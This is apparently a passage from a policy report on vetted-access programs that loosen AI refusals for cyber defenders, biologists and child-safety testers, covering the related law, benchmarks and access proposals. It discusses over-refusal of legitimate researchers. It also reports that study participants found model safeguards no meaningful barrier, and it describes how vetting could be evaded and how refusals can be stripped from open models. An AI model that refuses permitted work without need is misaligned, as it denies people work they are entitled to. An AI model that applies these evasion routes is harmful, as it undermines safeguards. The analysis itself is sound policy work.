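The defense can cover only tests of whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to do so. On a plain reading, that includes probing a model but not generating synthetic images to train a detector. This gap may soon affect platforms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in publicly shared content, from February 2027 if Parliament approves. Platforms need examples to build and check such detectors, so they will probably depend on organizations that can lawfully hold real material.

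The defense can also apply to extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made or shared without consent, and guidance on abusing children, so an authorized tester could check whether a language model gives advice on grooming. It does not cover terrorism offenses, so it does not help a team working on extremism, although ministers can amend the list of offenses through further regulations.

The same Act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense had not come into force by August 2026. According to the Home Office's child sexual abuse material factsheet (2026), it targets people who optimize models for this purpose and will not criminalize AI developers. A general-purpose language model without refusals does not obviously fit the definition, but an image model that offenders have trained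 on abuse images does, and a charity might well want to study one. Acting to prevent or investigate crime is a defense, but the charity would have to prove it after being charged. An authorization would protect the charity before it started the work.

### The EU ban

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM.

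The AI Act has a general exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A developer could rely on it when checking an unreleased model. It fits less well for a charity or platform testing a product already on sale. The exemption lifts only the AI Act's rules. National criminal law still determines whether a tester may create or keep an illegal image, so a developer that complies with the AI Act could still face prosecution in a member state.

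| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Can match hashes and must report CSAM; cannot generate it | Can seek authorization to test models once regulations exist; until then, testing is legally risky | Cannot supply or use a banned system; needs a basis in national law for any test that could create illegal images |
| Charity | An authorized hotline can hold CSAM and help others build detectors; cannot generate it | Same as a platform; the government has named the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester | Needs a basis in national law; the AI Act's testing exemption fits released products poorly |
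| AI developer | Can check training data against hashes and test harmless stand-ins; cannot generate CSAM | Same as a platform; the government has named developers as possible testers | Can use the AI Act's exemption before release, but national criminal law still applies |

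## How do access programs for cyber defenders work?

Cyber defenders, apparently unlike moderators, can apply through public programs for models that refuse fewer requests. The two main programs are OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both verify the applicant's identity and organization and set rules for account security. Neither requires users to show, each time they attack a system, that its owner has agreed. Google has a third program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

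### How Daybreak developed

OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model made for security work. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* reports that the model refused fewer security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and could analyze a compiled program without the source code. By then, OpenAI was opening Trusted Access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical infrastructure, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

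GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for organizations that secure critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI still blocked these users from some tasks, including credential theft and writing malware. In June, OpenAI released an update that Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described as more permissive. In August, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly in response to researchers who kept running into refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests on the company's test of advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

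The August release also divided the program, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that run essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page invites groups including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register for a share of the $1 billion.

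OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, on November 5. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, according to Shao. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level in the company's risk framework. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated one level lower, at High. At first, only selected Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI said the rest would get it over the following weeks, but according to its help pages, access still requires separate approval.

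A Red customer without that approval may not lose much, because Red customers can use Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with reduced refusals. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

### What the Blue and Red tiers unlock

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks, including penetration testing and exploit development. Blue members get reduced refusals on four general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. Red members get reduced refusals on all of these models and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

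A Blue member therefore has to choose between fewer refusals and OpenAI's strongest general-purpose models. An analyst whose malware sample keeps triggering Astra's safeguards can switch to GPT-6 Sol, which is a weaker model. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue members, and in November it expanded an early test of Astra for defensive work.

When OpenAI launched the tiers, it published examples of how its models answered the same request at different levels of access. In one example, a user requests a tool that gets past an operating system's protection for stored secrets and reads a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses both with ordinary safeguards and with Blue access. On the Red tier, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. A penetration tester could use such a tool to show a client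 what an intruder could take from a stolen laptop, but a thief could use it to take over accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it blocked even for approved users.

Blue access helps more with milder requests. In OpenAI's comparison from May, described earlier, users with the equivalent level of access could get a demonstration of a published flaw to check a patch.

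### Applying to Daybreak

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named on the form to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides whether the organization qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

Applicants cannot easily predict whether OpenAI will approve them. OpenAI says it may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned work, but it does not say what evidence would be enough or give a target time for a decision. One of its criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which seems likely to favor well-known companies over small ones. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

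Every Daybreak control is off by default, even after approval. An administrator turns the controls on for chosen employees, and separately for chosen projects on the API, the interface through which a company's own software uses a model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the employee also has to switch Daybreak on before making a request. A bank with thousands of staff can therefore reduce refusals for six security analysts without changing anyone else's safeguards. The analysts can also keep the ordinary safeguards for other work in Codex by leaving Daybreak off.

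More powerful models come with stricter security requirements. A Red customer must enforce single sign-on, meaning employees log in through the company's central account system. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must by default come from network addresses the customer has registered in advance (IP allowlisting), so a criminal who stole a login key could not use it from elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, also reports extra monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk behavior.

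Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few have Red access as an exception. An applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Existing members had until October 1 to meet these requirements. Enrolling turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message, so a thief can't log in with a stolen password. But a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

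### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how two separate programs led to the present one. Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to a group of organizations that secure the most critical software. The first Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security professionals. On October 6, after about six months, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a larger program in three tiers, all of which include access to Mythos.

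Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). But two days after expanding access, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. One possible reason is that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, as in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project to repair open-source software. OpenAI counts 1,885 issues identified, 661 patches produced and 458 patches accepted by the software's maintainers, though some of the issues may not need a patch.

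The lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Companies, independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, but Anthropic does not ask for proof of expertise at this level, and it aims to decide within two days. Mythos was available only to a chosen group of organizations in April, but by October independent researchers with a paid account could apply to use it.

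Red Team Access covers penetration testing, exploit development and building attack tools. Only organizations can apply, and up to 75 people in each can use it. Anthropic demands much more evidence here. A company's in-house team has to:

- prove that the company has a security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year
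- name the team and its lead, and give its approximate size
- confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- show its skill through professional certifications, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait.

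Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Each organization can have at most 25 users. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test this type of system and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time for the review.

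Applicants to each tier must state that they have certain security controls in place. Defense Access requires multi-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, and API keys that the organization replaces at least every seven days. From December 15, the login method must also resist phishing through fake login pages, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team applicants must also have company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

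Some activities remain off limits at every tier. Anthropic lists mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule won't catch people who hide their intent. Membership does not affect safeguards outside cybersecurity, so a hospital's approved penetration tester still faces the ordinary limits on questions about biology.

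### Confidential work and the provider's records

Defenders' requests can contain their clients' secrets and details of unfixed flaws, so providers' data retention is a problem for some applicants. Anthropic exempts only organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and only for internal work. It plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Members must normally accept human review of automated warnings, but customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service currently need an exemption because Bedrock does not support that review.

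OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak, so a customer has to request it for the specific organization and service it will use. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally also need what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had turned off data sharing. Some members objected, fearing that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This addresses the fear about competition but does not help a researcher whose client forbids sharing the data at all.

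### The two programs compared

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly defensive work | Blue | Defense Access |
| Authorized attacks | Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team Access, or Specialized Access for critical systems |
| Individual applicants | Blue only | Defense Access only |
| Strongest models at the defensive tier | Astra, with standard safeguards | Mythos, with reduced cyber safeguards |
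| Evidence of expertise | Questions about capabilities and planned work; no published checklist | None for Defense Access; detailed lists for Red Team Access |
| Account security | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber's API | Multi-factor login for all; device, network and staff checks from Red Team Access upward |
| User limit | None stated | 75 for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access |
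| Data retention | Standard, unless the customer arranges zero retention | Required, unless the organization has an exemption |
| Work for clients | Not allowed; separate partner program | Needs separate approval for each service |
| Target decision time | None stated | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access |

### How a small penetration-testing firm would apply

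Suppose a firm of eight people sells penetration tests to hospitals and regional banks. It has been in business for three years, and two of its six testers hold recognized certifications in offensive security. Public models help the firm find possible flaws but refuse to help it produce proof that an attacker could exploit them, which its clients pay for.

At OpenAI, the firm needs Daybreak Red. A registered company should not find the intake form or Persona's business check difficult, and the firm can set up single sign-on. The main obstacle is that OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work, which it defines as the authorized team's own work. It specifically excludes "externally offered security services", which are all this firm sells.

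OpenAI's other rules make the position less clear. OpenAI names penetration testing as a use for Red and allows members to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization. But the exclusion of external services is specific, and the firm would risk breaching OpenAI's terms if it relied on the argument that only its own staff, not its clients, would use the model. It would do better to get OpenAI's answer in writing before using Red on a client's systems. It could also apply to the Daybreak partner program, through which security companies build GPT Cyber models into the services they sell. With Red approval alone, the firm could still use the models to test its own systems and research flaws in common software.

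If OpenAI later approved the firm for GPT-6 Cyber, IP allowlisting would also apply, so a tester working at a hospital for a week would need to send API requests through an approved network.

Anthropic's rules are clearer, but the firm has to get two approvals. It first needs an Enterprise or API account, because the cheaper Team plan allows only Defense Access. One of its administrators then applies for Red Team Access on behalf of the whole firm.

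A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence in its own name. Anthropic accepts, among other things, a recognized testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. A CVE credit is easier to get than accreditation, and it shows that a firm can find a flaw but not how carefully it treats its clients' systems.

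This firm has none of these, so it uses the route that Anthropic created for smaller companies. It has to supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm narrowly meets all four requirements. If one of its certified testers left before it applied, it would no longer qualify by this route. It must also attest to the security controls, and for a firm of eight people, the background checks and company-owned devices may take more work than the application. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval.

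The firm can expect to get Defense Access quickly and then wait two weeks or more for the higher tier. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

Red Team Access still covers only the firm's own code and systems, so the firm next applies to use Claude for clients. Its business fits what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before the client receives it. The client may not send prompts or see raw output. In its application, the firm explains how the service runs, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm can be removed from the program if it serves clients before approval.

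After approval, an administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the six testers and turns off API keys. A firm this small will stay under the seat limit. A larger company needs to monitor its number of users, because every administrator counts as one and all its workspaces lose access if it exceeds the limit.

The firm should also tell its hospital clients that Anthropic will probably keep records of the work, because the published exemption from data retention covers only internal use. A client that cannot accept this will need a test done without Claude. The firm still has better prospects with Anthropic than with OpenAI, because Anthropic tells it in advance what evidence to provide and gives it a defined way to serve clients.

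### What the programs check and what they take on trust

The programs check identity and employer most thoroughly. An impostor who wanted Red Team Access through the route for small firms would need a company with at least a year's history, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. That should keep out most casual criminals. It would be a smaller obstacle for a government intelligence service, which could fund a real company and wait until it qualified.

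These checks focus on the organization and the person who applies, and the employer vouches for most of the other users. At a company with Anthropic's Red Team Access, an administrator can add anyone from the team named in the application without a new review. Anthropic requires these users to have passed background checks, and the employer attests that they have.

Both providers enforce some security practices through software. OpenAI can reject a GPT-6 Cyber request that comes from an unapproved network, and Anthropic keeps a workspace inactive until its login settings meet the requirements. Anthropic's rules on background checks and company-owned devices depend more on the customer's honesty. These measures make it harder for an outsider to steal access, but they do little to stop misuse by approved users, who can attack a stranger's server from an approved network while meeting every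 requirement.

The programs verify permission to attack a given target less than anything else. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that somebody approves each test in advance, but it does not ask to see the approvals. Its list of evidence for testing firms does not include that confirmation, although the firms work on other people's systems. A redacted contract proves that one client hired the firm in the past year, but not that the firm has permission to test its next target. Specialized Access goes furthest by requiring applicants to show that they are authorized to test a type of critical system, but this does not show that a particular test has been approved.

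OpenAI also relies mainly on legal attestations and terms of use. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has set. This guards against the model acting on other systems, but not against a researcher who had no right to set those targets. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

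Providers could verify some targets directly. Before customers can use the program through a cloud account, Anthropic makes them run a command to prove that they administer the account. A provider could ask for similar proof that a client controls a target, for instance by having the client place a code on its website before the test. This would work better for a single website than for a large network, where testers discover new machines as they go. It would not work for a researcher studying a private copy of some software, because there is no outside system to verify. Some clients would also not want an AI company to know whether or when they were being tested.

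## How do access programs for biologists and biosecurity teams work?

Access programs for biologists resemble those for cyber defenders, but they depend more on the applicant's institution. The provider vets an organization, gives it access to more detailed answers on dual-use biology, and still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs. Two published proposals would apply similar checks to specialized biological tools, but they differ greatly in how they would treat people outside large institutions.

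### Why providers restrict biology

AI models may let people without biological training do work that used to require years of it. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, studied this with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and UC Berkeley in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The team recruited novices with backgrounds in science, engineering or the humanities. Some could use only internet search, while the rest had several leading AI models. The 10 tasks came from eight existing benchmarks and were all done on a computer ("in silico"). They covered subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments and designing plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells). The longest tasks took up to 13 hours, and the team tracked progress every 30 minutes.

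The novices with models beat the internet-only group on nearly every task, and on several benchmarks they beat trained biologists. Their lead often grew as they spent longer on a task. The exception was a long virology task for which the team supplied a key reference paper, which probably left the models less to add. Nearly 90% of participants reported that the models' safeguards were no meaningful barrier. The best models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

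The study does not show that a novice could make a weapon, because someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get answers. The tasks were dual-use, so a model's help with them did not necessarily violate its developer's rules.

Scale Labs suggests that plausible but wrong answers to high-risk requests might deter misuse better than refusals, which users easily recognize and work around. For defenders, this would be worse than over-refusal, because a vaccine researcher can look elsewhere after a refusal but may design an experiment around a convincing false answer.

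Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a similar reason for restricting Claude Fable 5: the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Researchers who lose access because of such assessments mostly have to take them on trust, since outsiders have had little chance to check them. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it let third parties examine a nearly final version for several other risks.

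### Which questions should verified researchers be able to ask?

A program for verified biologists needs to define which knowledge a model can give to anyone, which it can give only to verified users, and which it should give to nobody. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that defines all three categories. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts by hand and agreed on them over three rounds of review.

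| Type of prompt | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Nobody |
| Dual-use research knowledge | 149 | Verified researchers with controlled access |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 prompts that a public model should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A few highly capable closed models refused the most, and no open-weight model refused even half. This may help explain why the novices met so little resistance, since someone with several models can ask a more permissive one when another refuses.

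Many models answered all 144 of SecureBio's harmless prompts, and the strictest answered 75%. Most refusals were on questions closely related to dangerous topics. LatchBio's benchmark results are less encouraging, but the two results are compatible because some of LatchBio's routine tasks would probably count as dual-use under SecureBio's definitions.

Refusal rates also changed during the three months SecureBio spent finishing the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the 398 risky prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added blocking at the API level, while it still answered as many harmless questions as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer of the risky prompts than at first, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A biosecurity team that depends on a model should therefore retest it from time to time, even if the model's name stays the same.

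SecureBio combines the 249 highest-risk prompts and the 149 dual-use prompts into a single score. The combined score suits public models, but it would penalize a low-refusal variant for giving verified researchers the answers they are supposed to get. A provider could score the two sets separately to check that the variant answers the dual-use prompts while still refusing the highest-risk ones. AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the prompts from SecureBio.

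### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for vetted organizations that want to use the company's mainline models for biology. OpenAI directs organizations that need its "most bio-capable models" for frontier research to a separate program, GPT-Rosalind. The choice therefore depends on whether the mainline models refuse an applicant's requests or aren't capable enough for its work. A public-health team whose questions about published virology keep triggering refusals would start with Trusted Access. A group designing new treatments may need GPT-Rosalind.

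According to OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. This is close to the boundary that SecureBio draws. The program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and they have to ask their account representative for an application.

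To get Trusted Access, an applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission. Permitted uses include vaccine and diagnostic development, public-health work, biosafety and biosecurity, but each customer may do only what its approved application describes. A team approved for vaccine research would have to tell OpenAI before starting a very different project.

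The terms also cover the risk from an organization's own staff. OpenAI asks the organization to attest that it has:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting misconduct, such as anonymous reports
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the program

Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone uses a customer's credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party brings a claim over it, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this.

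OpenAI puts more weight on insider threats in its biology program than in its program for cyber defenders. That makes sense, because an approved researcher may have laboratory skills and equipment that someone using a stolen password lacks. But the insider-threat requirements are attestations, and they work better at a university with a security office than in a group of three, where the person watching for insider threats may also be the heaviest user. The 24-hour reporting limit also covers suspicions, so even a small team needs someone who can recognize and report a problem on a weekend.

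### Anthropic's move from exemptions to a program

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Users with a legitimate business need could get a model without these classifiers. Staff vetted each user manually, checking whether the organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. Anthropic also paid outside firms to look for leaked login keys, especially those of exempt organizations, because a stolen key could give a stranger the less restricted model.

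Far more biologists needed an exception after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic made the block this broad so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked internal and outside experts to comment. They then used the rules to make new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

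The change mostly benefited students, clinicians and patients trying to understand lab results. Anthropic still blocked dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the change helped biosecurity teams. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, which Anthropic gives as an example of why legitimate research is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

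Anthropic promised professional biologists a trusted access program instead. Later in August, its *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was building one with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models for this work. The program became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. By November, it covered the newest model for this work, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

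On a general test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%. Many scientists would therefore gain almost nothing from verification. People who work on dual-use subjects would gain more, and the relaxed safeguards may matter more to them than having the strongest model. On a protein-design test, Claude Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored 82.6%, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2.

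Confidentiality may still be an obstacle. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. It offers some cyber customers an exemption until customers can store the data themselves, but does not offer one to life scientists. A company working on an unpatented drug, or a hospital with patient records, may have to withhold its most sensitive material from the models.

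### NTI's framework for biological tools

Biologists also use specialized models, trained on biological data, that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. Many come from academic groups that release everything openly and have no staff to vet users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a system for managing access to these tools. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and discussed a draft at a workshop.

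Under the framework, the checks on a user depend on the tool's risk and the kind of access. Above the lowest risk level, users of a hosted tool face checks one step lighter than users who download the same tool, because a host can monitor use.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
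| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The host checks that a user is identifiable and legitimate by verifying an email address or phone number and looking for a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also have a reason for access face stricter identity checks, such as a video call or a government ID, and have to show that they belong to the scientific community, for instance through publications or conferences. If access is for a specific project, the host examines evidence such as a grant or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often go further and require a biosafety officer's signature when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin.

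The developer sets the risk level based on how somemight misuse the tool. The level can rise if the tool is trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or is useful across many organisms. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules would be level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data would be level 4.

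This leaves important decisions to people who may lack the expertise. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers cannot carry out a full risk assessment, and that a laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. They want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and vet users. Such platforms would be expensive, and if the US government ran one, some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use it.

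### Letting institutions vouch for scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions do the vetting. It argues that content filters fall short because nobody can reliably tell from a newly designed sequence whether it would be dangerous. Screening software can detect a resemblance to a known pathogen but misses designs that resemble nothing known. The paper therefore borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions.

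Under the scheme, a researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or other research institution. The institution confirms who the researcher is and vouches for the proposed use. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust, with stricter requirements for more dangerous ones among its tools, and rejects anyone on government exclusion lists, such as sanctions lists. The US already divides responsibility similarly for dangerous pathogens, where institutions register and control access day to day.

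The host then screens what the model produces. If a vaccine researcher's designs resemble parts of an influenza virus, a reviewer can confirm that they fit the stated purpose and let the work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, would lead to a closer investigation. The host also looks for suspicious patterns over longer periods, but a person must review the case before anyone loses access.

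An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool can lose access for all its staff, which gives it a strong incentive to vet carefully. Hosts would also share lists of excluded users and institutions, so that someone removed from one platform could not move to another. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution, and that a careful insider could still misuse a tool slowly. They want hosts to keep these tools closed because the scheme cannot control models that users run on their own machines.

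### An independent biosecurity analyst

Suppose a virologist leaves a public-health agency and starts writing outbreak risk assessments for charities. The virologist works alone and needs detailed help with published virology, but some public models refuse to give it.

OpenAI's Trusted Access is a poor fit for the analyst, because applicants need an organization and a purpose that matches its mission. The analyst could register a company, but would then be responsible for detecting insider threats while being its only employee. Anthropic's program is for life-science professionals, which may include people who work alone. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is available to "vetted organizations", but it uses similar language about its cybersecurity access, which is open to individuals, so the analyst has reason to apply. Anthropic's free credits for scientists are unlikely to help, because a help page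 lists affiliation with a research institution among the criteria and rules out access to nonpublic models.

NTI's framework works much better for this analyst. Taking part in a relevant professional group could be enough to get access to a hosted medium-risk tool. For a hosted high-risk tool, the analyst could take a video call and point to past publications. Downloading a high-risk model would be harder, because the host would want evidence of a specific project. A contract from one of the charities might provide that evidence.

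Under Know Your Scientist, an outside analyst needs a sponsor. A university can vouch for an outsider, but it must then oversee that person's work, and any misuse would damage its standing with the model's hosts. Feldman and colleagues regard an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair to independent researchers, because a university that could lose access for all its biologists has good reason to turn away even an honest researcher it doesn't know.

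Monitoring would also work badly for the analyst. Someone who assesses outbreak risks may ask about many pathogens in a month, which could look suspicious. But if the host accepts "biosecurity assessment" as a stated purpose, almost any request will fit. Approving each assessment separately would let reviewers check requests against a specific project.

### A laboratory in a poor country

A public laboratory with six staff in a low-income country might sequence samples from suspected outbreaks but use free email accounts, have few publications and lack a biosafety committee.

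This laboratory can at least apply to OpenAI as an organization. It would have to name someone to oversee access, which is manageable, and promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs, which could alarm a health ministry. Government bodies are exempt from that promise only if their country's law forbids it. The laboratory could ask Anthropic for credits worth up to $50,000 per project, but it would have to apply separately for reduced safeguards.

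Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy tend to favor well-resourced, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. Their framework partly compensates by accepting other evidence of legitimacy. An automated check might reject the laboratory's email address, but a human reviewer could look at the ministry's website or accept a reasonable explanation. With hosted tools, the laboratory also doesn't have to buy powerful computers. If its internet connection often fails, though, it may need to download the tool, which requires stricter checks.

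Know Your Scientist would put the laboratory at a greater disadvantage. The paper suggests that hosts judge institutions by factors such as a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a record of compliance or an existing relationship with the host, none of which this laboratory has. A host could set a lower threshold for low-risk tools, but for anything else the laboratory would probably need a foreign university to sponsor it. Finding a sponsor during an outbreak could take longer than the sequencing. If the university later lost its trusted status because of somebody else's misconduct, the laboratory could lose access too. The paper leaves each host to arrange appeals.

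An organization that already funds or works with the laboratory would be a better sponsor. Carter and Butchello suggest building platforms around such communities. They report that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to an equitable platform for its own biological AI tools. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept endorsements from funders like this for their own programs. A funder may hesitate to vouch for dozens of small laboratories if one bad case would end access for all of them. Providers should therefore normally suspend only the laboratory involved, unless the funder was careless.

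## How easily are refusals removed from open models, and can it be prevented?

Refusals are easy and cheap to remove from open-weight models, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent it. The access programs for cyber defenders and biologists avoid this problem by keeping the model on the provider's servers.

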